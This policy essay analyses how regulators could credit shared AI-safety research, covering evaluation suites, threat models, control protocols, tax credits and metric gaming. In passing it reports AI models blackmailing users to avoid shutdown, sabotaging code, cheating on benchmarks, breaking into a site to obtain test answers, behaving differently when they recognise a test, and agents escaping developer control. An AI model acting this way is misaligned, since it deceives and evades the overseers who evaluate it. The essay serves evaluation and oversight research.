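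However, the deterrent is weaker when the work is less valuable as a secret. A will not give away its best methods for credits, but it might gladly publish failed experiments or methods that its rivals already know. If the regulator accepted 40 units of such work at a weight of 1.8, A would again collect credits worth 36. Somebody still has to judge whether work has a real bearing on safety and reject it if it doesn't, though this is easier than deciding how far a mixed project leans one way or the other.

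Publication also spreads any capability progress that occurs. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on open capability research. Its plan leaves companies only 5% for such research, so this would double the effective amount, though the true effect could be larger or smaller. The group also thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to publish all AI research alone than as part of an international deal, which is one reason it limits the domestic rule to safety work.

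The AI Futures Project's main worry is that publication could make the research less useful. If a company must publish everything, it will keep its production code and newest algorithms out of its safety experiments. Developer A might test an oversight protocol on an old model with simplified training code. Even if it published every line, B to E would still not know whether the protocol works on the kind of model they are about to release. Allowing more redactions would make the experiments more realistic, but it would also make capability work easier to hide, especially if a method works only with the parts that A has withheld. The group says it is unsure how to balance these risks.

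It therefore describes what it considers a competitive alternative. Auditors would check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by building any capability insights into its leading models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum according to those gains. A company could use its production code freely under this rule, but the regulator would again depend on someone being able to tell safety work from capability work.

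### Classifying the work directly

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 disclosure scheme shows what classifying the work would require. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owned it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents it started. For a model in use, the log would record how much text it processed and whether any of that text later went into training. Staff would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.

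The company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used. Larsen and Dean suggest making the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later moving it into financial reports, where a false statement has heavier consequences.

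A little arithmetic shows what the sample can catch. If disguised capability projects make up a share p of the compute on the non-capability side, the chance that at least one of them appears among 30 draws is:

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

If p is 10%, the chance is about 96%, but if p is 2%, it is only 45%. Someone also has to recognise the project from the company's own description. Sampling should therefore expose a company that mislabels on a large scale, but it will often miss one that does so occasionally.

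Larsen and Dean count work as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This rule is prudent for the scheme's original purpose of capping capability research, since a company cannot escape the cap by adding a safety benefit. Under a safety minimum, the same rule would deny credit to much valuable safety research. Mixed projects can count under the publication rule, because rivals receive the capability part as well.

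The two approaches fit together better than their different aims suggest. The AI Futures Project's auditors would need a complete record of what ran on the safety compute. Without one, a company could publish its less interesting results and keep the rest. Larsen and Dean's logs would supply that record, but they would show little about work on threat models, so an auditor would have to check staff hours and invoices for that.

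### Two designs for a tax credit

Tax proposals that would reward companies for safety research, rather than require it, have also had to define which research qualifies. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, published in March 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a 25% credit. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. To claim it, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of more powerful models. The credit would expire after ten years.

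The list of qualifying research is broad, with eight areas that include alignment, protection against attacks, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", the last of which could cover a good deal of ordinary product design. The duty to publish is the main filter. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, adds that publication would give outsiders a simple way to judge whether the credit was producing worthwhile research. But companies could redact their findings for security reasons, and the Treasury and the tax authority would set the publication standards later. Neither document describes an independent expert who would compare the published version with the full results, as the AI Futures Project's auditors would.

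Haykel's worked example also leaves the size of the reward unclear. A company spends $40 million on qualifying research, and Haykel treats 25% of that, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the exemption would save the company $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent, while an ordinary 25% credit would save it the full $10 million.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy safe products. It would also take tax benefits back from developers of unsafe systems and spend the money on public safety projects. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a shorter essay, calls the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection to such subsidies. The authors propose to address this with audits and attestation, in which someone formally vouches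 for a claim.

The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the proposal, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, explains that the authors would begin with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research, interpretability and tests of resistance to attack, and refine them as the field matures. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability research. Narotzki also notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to evaluate the claims. The summary of the draft on Arbel's website lists detailed safety documentation and emerging industry benchmarks as further aids. The benchmarks are the weakest of these because many of them track capability, a problem Arbel acknowledges in the later essay.

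Taking the money back after a serious failure would give the authorities a check that does not depend on classifying research in advance. This check suits work on a company's own model better than shared tools. If A built a good suite and then had an accident with an unrelated product, it would lose its credits for reasons unrelated to the suite's quality. And a company whose research was useless might never have an accident, and so would keep its credits.

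Arbel doubts that companies would cheat much, because they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, and an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would gain them little and could damage their reputation. This argument is persuasive for money diverted into new capability projects, but a company can also relabel projects it already funds, as A did with its work on instructions. Relabelling takes little effort, and a company gains more from it under a binding obligation than under a modest subsidy, because every false credit replaces safety work it would otherwise have to do.

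A duty to publish is the better starting point for shared tools, since a tool that stays inside one company helps nobody else. Audits suit assurance work on a specific model, because a company cannot publish a full account of its own model's weaknesses without helping people exploit them. A scheme that credits both kinds of work needs both methods. It also needs auditors for the shared work, to check redactions and reject irrelevant projects.

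### What it takes to release a tool

A duty to publish findings would not by itself give rivals access to A's evaluation suite. A could publish a paper describing the suite and the scores of its own models, and keep the software private. For a tool, release should mean that B can run it, get the right scores and legally rely on them when deciding whether to launch a model.

The licence comes first. Desai and colleagues studied only tests whose questions and scoring rules were public and licensed for research. That is a reasonable minimum for academics, but it would not be enough for B, whose use is commercial. A's licence should let anyone use and change the suite for any purpose, publish the results (including bad results for A's models) and use any patents involved.

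Arbel suggests that inventors of safety techniques could license their patents to anyone on fair terms at modest royalties. That makes sense where royalties are the inventor's only reward. Here the credit already rewards A, so free use should be a condition of the premium. Volvo set a precedent in 1959 when it in effect gave its three-point seat belt to the car industry.

Documentation matters because if A released its questions without the exact prompts, model settings and scoring code, B could run what looked like the same test and get quite different results. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large collection of test results. The rankings agreed well on ten tests, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where a model's free-form answer had to match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because the two teams had worded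 their prompts differently.

The documentation should also explain what the suite is meant to measure and what it leaves out, as Desai and colleagues recommend. To protect users from the mistakes described above, it should report the suite's correlation with general capability, the models used to calculate that correlation, and the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

A regulator could check all this cheaply. Wang and colleagues released their saved model outputs and analysis scripts, so anyone can recompute their results without paying for access to a model. Repeating the original runs is harder because it requires accounts with the companies that host the models, and those companies may change the models. An outside engineer could therefore recompute A's published scores from A's saved outputs and should get exactly the same numbers. The engineer could then run the suite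 on a model that anyone can download, where the scores should match apart from random variation. The suite would count as released only if the engineer could get it working without help from A's staff.

A released suite also needs maintenance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several of the most-cited tests of AI agents needed substantial correction after independent researchers re-examined them. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 tests because the best models scored hardly better on those four than middling models did.

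The regulator could award credits in instalments to keep a suite maintained. Developer A might receive 48 of its 72 credits on release, and 12 more in each of the next two years if it had corrected reported errors and replaced outdated questions. If A stopped maintaining the suite, the licence would let C take it over and earn the remaining credits.

### Sharing what should not be public

Some shared work, such as Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards, would do harm if published openly. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several legitimate reasons for withholding results. The results may describe successful attacks on models already in use, or help others build more capable models. They may also end up in training data, where a model could pick up bad behaviour from descriptions of it. Test questions may end up there too, and a model that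 has seen the answers will pass without the ability or restraint the test is meant to measure.

Companies may also have less respectable reasons. The essay suggests that a developer might want to remain "the only safe lab", or to keep a head start for when regulation tightens. It acknowledges that this is speculative, and considers ordinary causes such as lack of time a likely explanation for most unpublished safety work. Still, a regulator can't rely on a company's word alone that something is too dangerous to share. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious users. An application for restricted release could include the same assessment, and an auditor with the full material could accept or reject it.

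Restricted sharing can preserve most of the deterrent that publication provides, because the deterrent comes from rivals getting the results. If A has to share a sensitive tool with B, C, D and E, it still gives them any capability advance hidden inside. Showing the tool only to an auditor gives its rivals nothing, so the regulator must again rely on the auditor's judgement.

Who should see the material depends on the danger. Security teams at the other four developers need the details of an attack quickly so that they can check their defences. None of those developers should see hidden test questions, because any of them might train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. An independent custodian, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, could hold the questions and run them on anyone's model on equal terms. A would publish the scoring method and a few sample questions.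 The custodian would also have to replace some questions before testing A's models, since A wrote the originals.

A threat model can often be split into a public part and a restricted annex. The public part would describe who might cause the harm, the general route, and the points where a developer could intervene. The annex would hold the technical steps that an attacker could copy. The annex would earn A the premium only if every developer under the obligation could obtain it on the same terms. The auditor would review the restriction each year, so that A published the details once developers had fixed the weakness.

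The industry already has a channel for some of this. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description does not appear to cover countermeasures and does not make clear how binding the agreement is. A credit could reward companies for sharing countermeasures through the forum as well, but developers outside it would also need access. Work that A shares only with its auditor may still deserve credit, at a weight of 1, as assurance for A's own model.

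## How far evaluations, threat models and oversight protocols carry over between models

Suppose developer A has released its suite under an open licence, and an outside engineer has confirmed that it works. Developer B, which is about to launch a model, could still get nothing from it. The software might not run on B's model. It might run but give a score that means something different from the same score for A's model. Or the score might be comparable but still not help B decide whether to launch. Each failure reduces what rivals gain from the tool, and so the weight it should get.

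### Running a test on another company's model

Companies let outside software use their models through an API, which takes in text and returns the model's answers. Each company's API has different rules, so a test written for one may fail on another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, addresses this with Inspect, a free framework that gives tests a common way to reach models from different companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs its evaluations on Inspect. In June 2026 AISI also released parts of the other software behind its tests.

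Anthropic built Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, on Inspect. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher first describes a scenario in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on 36 scales, such as user deception and self-preservation. Anthropic used Petri to rebuild, in about 15 minutes, an experiment that had taken it more than an afternoon to build from scratch.

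In the October 2025 pilot of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several companies. Most of the models handled the format, but two, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, often got the tool-calling syntax wrong when accessed through a reseller, which made their results hard to interpret. Petri applies one cautious set of rules about message order so that nearly every API accepts its conversations, but these rules prevent it from staging a few kinds of conversation on some models.

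In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house alignment tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called the collaboration the first of its kind. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models so the tests could run. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic still had to change or leave out some tests. It could not test o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the API that o3-pro needed. It also dropped every test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning.

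In tests involving tools, Anthropic mostly used a text-only set-up that it had tuned for Claude instead of OpenAI's own tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts, typically ending their turn without using a tool after writing that they would. One set of hand-built scenarios needed changes before it could be run on o3 and o4-mini, so their scores were not comparable with the other models'.

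Bowman and colleagues therefore relied on broad impressions. They judged that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. They thought the tool errors had little effect on these findings but made results from the complicated deception and self-preservation scenarios harder to interpret. They expect joint exercises to remain a small part of their work because of the logistics, and think openly releasing test materials would be easier to scale. That supports giving the premium for open release, which helps every developer, rather than for tests that two companies arrange between themselves.

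AISI has since built its own add-on to Petri, which simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to Anthropic, the institute also made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see its results as neutral. This is good evidence that a well-built suite can run on many companies' models, though AISI's add-on suggests that a serious user will want to rebuild part of it.

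### What a score depends on besides the model

Simple question-and-answer tests carry over well between models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 questions, depending on the prompt and settings. Chance alone could produce a spread like that, because a score of about 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points.

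Tests of AI agents carry over between models much less well, because the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on another agent test between its own API and the standard one. The model was the same in each comparison, but a gap that size between two models would look like a large difference in ability.

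Test results also depend on how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may read or write. AISI normally limits its cyberattack tests to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI has used up to 100 million in experiments and thinks the lower limit understates what recent models can do. The newest models gain most from the extra tokens, so a limit that was harmless when A wrote its suite could increasingly understate what later models can do.

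The scoring rule can change an evaluation's result even when the runs are the same. METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time, and it normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11.3 hours under that rule and more than 270 hours when rule-breaking runs counted as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. The suite had worked well on models that mostly followed the rules, but it was nearly useless for measuring a model that often broke them.

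The choice of judge is another source of error in Petri. To limit it, Anthropic had five models each serve as both auditor and judge in the pilot, which gave 25 pairings and 2,775 scores for each model tested. As a judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely about other developers' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble as an auditor and mistook itself for the model under test in about 10% of transcripts. If B used its own model as the judge, that choice alone could improve its tested model's score.

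Anthropic warns that Petri's scores mean little in absolute terms. They depend on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Comparing models on the same scenarios is more informative. B could therefore learn from Petri that its new model deceives users more often than its last one, but not that the new model's rate of deception is low enough for release.

Because of these problems, a suite needs to be run in two ways. A regulator that wants to compare B's model with C's needs the same scaffold, budget and judge for both. To decide whether its own model is dangerous, B needs the strongest scaffold and largest budget it can arrange, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Epoch AI also distinguishes between comparing models and finding the limit of what they can do. A should therefore release the suite with a standard set-up that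 is easy to replace.

Findings carry over between models less reliably than tools do. When Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing, it tested whether suspicious hints in a scenario, such as a note that a regulator must not find out, made models more likely to report wrongdoing. The hints had a measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 but not on the other models tested. A rival developer could reuse the experiment, but it would have been wrong to assume that the hints would affect its own models in the same way.

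### When models recognise the test

A test can guide a decision to release a model only if the model behaves roughly the same way in the test as it will in use, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered the possibility that it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs.

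A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic examined the same model's internal workings during its own audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how behaviour changed, or in which direction. Outsiders need that information to correct the scores.

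Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, the opposite of what one might expect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, 57–84% of test runs contained a remark about being evaluated, compared with 5–24% of the cases from real use.

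The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warnings themselves for a trick. Those figures alone could reflect differences between easy and hard cases, but Hsu and Arnesen also found experimentally that telling a model the right or wrong purpose moved its score up or down substantially, whereas telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.

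The comparison covers only six models from one company and matches test cases to real ones only approximately, but it still gives anyone who borrows a suite reason for caution. If B's model tends to misread the purpose of A's scenarios and A's model doesn't, the two will get different scores even when they behave the same way in use. A newer model can also react to a cue that its predecessor ignored. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) reports a quick and tentative trial in which adding one line about a benchmark cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

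OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models that scored better on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. The ranking of models therefore carried over even though the level of performance did not, much as Anthropic says of Petri.

A ranking is only a modest help with a launch, and OpenAI has tested a method that also aims to predict how often a model will misbehave. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the method, in which the new model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests and 50% for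 random guessing.

This is OpenAI's evaluation of its own method, and its standard tests may be worse than A's suite would be. But if the difference holds up elsewhere, it weakens the case for a large premium on shared suites of hand-written scenarios. The better method is easy to describe and copy, but it needs records of real use. OpenAI notes that these records are private and often available only to the company that built the model. Developer A could share its code with B but would have to keep the conversations private, so B would gain little from the code if it had few customers of its own.

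Better scenarios can narrow the gap. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the existing scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible moves. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. They also surrounded the temptations with more ordinary material, and some models then seem to have missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in the new version could therefore mean better behaviour or a less noticeable temptation. Anyone who updates a suite needs to run both versions on a few of the same models, or users will mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

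The largest gains in realism come from material that a developer doesn't share. In a fellowship project, Anthropic gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployed model receives), tool definitions and code. In audits that tested whether models game a task, the scenarios' win rate on a realism measure rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Dish, an add-on to the latest version of Petri, uses the tested model's own system prompt and scaffold. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also builds scenarios from its internal transcripts.

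To get the most from A's suite, B would have to adapt it using its own prompts, tools and transcripts. If that takes 8 units of spending, it should earn 8 credits as assurance for B's model, because the result helps only B. A's general version earns the premium. A suite that is easy to adapt is worth more to B through E than one that is slightly better when first downloaded.

### Saturated suites and leaked questions

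Saturation, which ended CORE-Bench's usefulness, makes it hard to tell strong models apart statistically. Suppose one model fails 100 of a test's 200 tasks and another fails 50. The difference is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.7, so the second model is clearly better. Later, two stronger models fail 10 and 5. The second again fails half as often, but the difference is now 2.5 points with a standard error of about 1.9, which could easily be chance. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument with a limited range, and notes that a test with tasks of similar difficulty measures precisely over a narrow range, while one with tasks of varied difficulty stays useful longer but measures less precisely at any one point.

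In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

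The survey may have been the best evidence available, but B could not have used it. Its sixteen respondents work with Claude every day and have no particular knowledge of B's model. B would have to ask its own staff, who might set a different standard for an entry-level researcher. When a shared suite saturates, developers fall back on evidence like this, which applies only to their own models. Renewing suites before they saturate therefore also keeps developers' safety claims comparable.

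AISI may soon face the same problem with its cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. By May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Those results still leave room to measure improvement, but both ranges were once unsolved.

Leaks can spoil a suite before models become good enough to saturate it. An agent may have seen test questions in training, and if it has web access, it can also look up the answers during the test. Epoch AI notes that agents sometimes find the original dataset, or a site that has copied part of it, and that testers have to keep adding such sites to a blocklist. Every developer that B to E allow to use the suite therefore takes on the small, ongoing task of updating a blocklist, unless A or a custodian maintains one for all of them.

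A leak also distorts comparisons, because models differ in how readily they look for answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models sometimes broke the rules, including by searching for solutions online. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and attributed the differences largely to training. Two equally able models could therefore get different scores on a leaked suite, and the more dishonest one would look more capable. On a test of dangerous abilities, it would also look more dangerous. It may be, but because of its willingness to cheat, which the test was not built to detect.

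### Threat models

A threat model contains no code to run, so any developer that can read one can use it. Some parts will apply to the developer's own model more than others. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in late 2025 covered some of the same broad routes to disaster, including models that help people with modest skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons and models that greatly speed up AI research. Their formal thresholds differed. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic kept the subject under review without one.

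The European Union's Code of Practice more explicitly separates out the work that carries over between models. For each serious risk, signatories must gather "model-independent information" as well as evaluate the model itself. The Code's examples include literature reviews, records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. If five developers each commission the same literature review on how an attacker might use AI against a power grid, four of the reviews are largely redundant. A single shared review would be a natural candidate for the premium.

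The label is an imperfect guide to what rivals could reuse, because the Code's examples also include reviews of training data, which differ between developers. The category also leaves out some work worth sharing. For example, a good method for estimating how much a model would help an attacker could be useful to all five developers, although each estimate would apply to only one model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied the same threat model to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. The threat was that AI agents inside a developer might set themselves up to run outside its control. METR still needed evidence from each company about its own agents and safeguards. The report is also the closest thing in 2026 to a successor to the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, with an outside body doing the assessment instead of the two rivals.

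Threat models tend to go out of date slowly, because the ways people could misuse a model change less between releases than the model's abilities do. But a single event can make a threat model incomplete. In 2026, OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solution to a test. After that, every developer whose threat model assumed that testing was safe and danger began at release needed to revise it.

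Revising a threat model often leads to new test scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues returned to 2025 experiments that included models blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. They added four more failures by newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Because a revised threat model shows where a test suite has gaps, a regulator could ask for both to be renewed together.

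### Control protocols

Developers can share a control protocol's design, its software and the reasons for each rule, but the assurance it gives depends on what the models involved can do. Evidence that a protocol works with one developer's models does not establish that it works with another's, and the first developer has to show this again for each new model it builds. OpenAI likewise says of alignment evidence in general that what justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

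Credit for the protocol therefore has two parts. A could earn the premium once for the design together with a method for testing it, and more if A later improves the design. Each developer should earn credit at a weight of 1 for tests with its own models, and only for the model tested.

### How long a credit should last

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. They treat test suites that measure ability separately from those that measure behaviour because the two fail in different ways.

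| Output | Runs on another model? | Result means the same there? | Leads to a safer decision? | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework, such as Inspect | Yes, for most APIs | Gives no result of its own | Only through the tests run on it | Slowly, with upkeep |
| Suite measuring ability | Usually, after some adaptation | Only with the same scaffold, budget and scoring | Yes, until models saturate it | Fast, often within two years |
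| Suite measuring behaviour | Usually, after some adaptation | Rankings fairly well, levels poorly | Mostly when adapted to the developer's own set-up | Fast, sometimes within one model generation |
| Threat model | Nothing to run | The route does, the likelihood doesn't | Yes, with facts about the developer's own model | Slowly, but an incident can date it at once |
| Control protocol | The design often does | No | Only after tests with the developer's own models | The design slowly, the evidence with each new model |

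A single expiry date would not suit every credit, because some tools and methods stay current longer than others. Under the instalment plan described earlier, A receives its last 12 credits two years after release. An evaluation suite that lasted fifteen months, as CORE-Bench did, would be out of date nine months before then, while a threat model might need no work in those two years.

Expiry could instead depend on events, such as the arrival of a model that differs too much from those the evidence covered. Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is a partial precedent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company also applied its conclusion to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". The European Code similarly waives outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer"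 than one already assessed, judged partly by its scores on light benchmarks.

For a suite measuring ability, the event could be that the best models from two developers score too close to the maximum for the suite to distinguish them. For a suite measuring behaviour, it could be a new model that recognises the test far more often than earlier ones did, or a check against real use that shows the suite no longer ranks models correctly. A threat model would come up for review after a serious incident, and otherwise perhaps every two years. An outside engineer or custodian should decide when the event has occurred, because A would lose credits by admitting it.

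An instalment of 12 credits may be too little to get an expired suite renewed. At a shadow cost of 0.5, the 12 credits are worth 6 units to A. If new questions cost 10 units, A will write them only if they are worth at least 4 to A, which means 20 to the five developers together. A would turn down a renewal that costs 10 and is worth 15 to the five.

Treating a major renewal as new shared work fixes this. At a weight of 1.8, A's 10 units earn 18 credits worth 9, so A goes ahead if the new questions are worth at least 1 to it, or 5 to the five developers together. That equals what A would gain by spending the same 10 units on its own model. The 12-credit instalments can then cover routine work, such as correcting errors and keeping up with API changes.

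But awarding the full premium for renewals could tempt A to build suites that wear out quickly, by giving them tasks of nearly the same difficulty, and collect 18 credits for every 10 units it spends on replacing them. The regulator could discourage this by holding back more of the original 72 credits until the suite had lasted a year, and by letting any of the five developers do the renewal. It should not reward suites for longevity alone, because A could then pad them with tasks so hard that no model will pass them for years, and B would learn nothing from those either.

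## Measuring what other developers gain from a shared output

A premium on shared work makes sense only if other developers gain from it. A regulator could estimate that gain from what a tool cost to make, how many tools and papers a developer releases and how often others cite them, how often rivals use a tool, how much money it saves them, or how far it lowers the risk of an accident. Cost is the easiest to establish but is the weakest evidence of the benefit. The regulator most wants to know the reduction in risk, but nobody can measure it directly.

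### Cost, and the average benefit to others

The examples so far have all based credits on cost, which an auditor can check against Developer A's payroll records, invoices and compute logs for its suite. But a suite that nobody uses can cost as much as one that all five developers rely on, and a team that does the same work in half the time receives half the credits.

A can also inflate the suite's cost, for example by charging it for engineers who spent most of the year on A's products. At a weight of 1.8 and a shadow cost of 0.5 (what A would gain from owing one credit less), each unit of existing spending that A charges to the suite earns credits worth 0.9.

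A regulator that credits work by its cost needs another source for the weight it gives shared outputs, and the economics of research spillovers could provide one. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated that research by US firms returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the same method to 1,985 firms with data up to 2015 and estimated a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%, a ratio of about four.

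One firm's research can help another firm, which may learn from the discoveries. It can also hurt that firm by drawing away its customers with better products, which economists call business stealing. To separate the two effects, the economists used patent fields to measure how similar each pair of firms was in technology, and the industries they sold in to measure how closely they competed. They then compared how a firm fared when firms with similar technology did more research and when its competitors did. Because a boom could raise both research and productivity, they used changes in tax credits, which alter the price of research for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects.

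In the earlier formula, at a shadow cost of 0.5, a ratio of two gives a weight of 1.5 and a ratio of four gives 1.75. The difference is modest. This helps because Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) still finds little consensus on how large the benefits of research are or how to measure spillovers.

The estimates are averages over all kinds of commercial research, though, so a regulator can't use them to tell a good safety tool from a bad one. A regulator also couldn't repeat the exercise on A to E, because the method requires firms that share a technology without sharing customers, and the five developers share both. Their safety tools would also rarely appear in patent records.

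Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, note that firms also pass on technology voluntarily, through deals in the market for technology. Counting these deals narrows the gap between social and private returns. Counting them matters less for an open suite, because A gives it away.

### Counting outputs and citations

Anyone can count the tools and papers a developer has released and the references to them. This count misses use that leaves no public trace, such as when E adopts A's oversight protocol internally. It also rewards a developer for releasing ten small things instead of one large one. A cryptocurrency project called tea showed how bad this can get when it tried to reward the maintainers of open-source software.

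Programmers build software from reusable pieces of code called packages, many of which depend on other packages. tea planned to reward a package according to how many others depended on it, much as a university might reward a paper for its citations. *What happened to tea* (2026) explains that this plan was flawed because registering a package name is free and declaring a dependency takes one line of text. In February 2024, tea opened a trial in which participants earned points that it would later convert into tokens. New publications on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, soon rose to more than seven times their normal daily volume.

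The security firm Phylum estimated that tea spam made up between 613,000 and 667,000 of the more than 890,000 packages added to npm over six months in 2024, according to DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam*. AWS reports in *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* that Amazon's researchers had identified another large batch by 12 November 2025. AWS described the packages as self-replicating, but Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, traced them to about a dozen accounts whose owners ran a publishing script by hand.

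Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025) made the most careful count in *Spilling the Tea*, examining 3.9 million npm packages as they stood in March 2025. They found that people had registered 50,953 of them for rewards, and judged 98.6% of those to be likely spam. Adding the fake packages created to depend on them brought the total to 207,101. This is about a third of Phylum's estimate, so the true scale is uncertain. Only seven of the registered packages had at least 100,000 downloads a week.

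tea had expected some cheating. It limited how much of its rank a package could pass on to the packages it depended on, and it watched for suspicious growth in the number of dependents. Neither measure stopped the flood, and tea suspended rewards in November 2025. When official trading in the token began in June 2026, its price fell by 75% in the first hour. The spammers had therefore done most of their work for points that might one day be worth something. The cost of cleaning up fell on npm and other registries, which had no part in the scheme.

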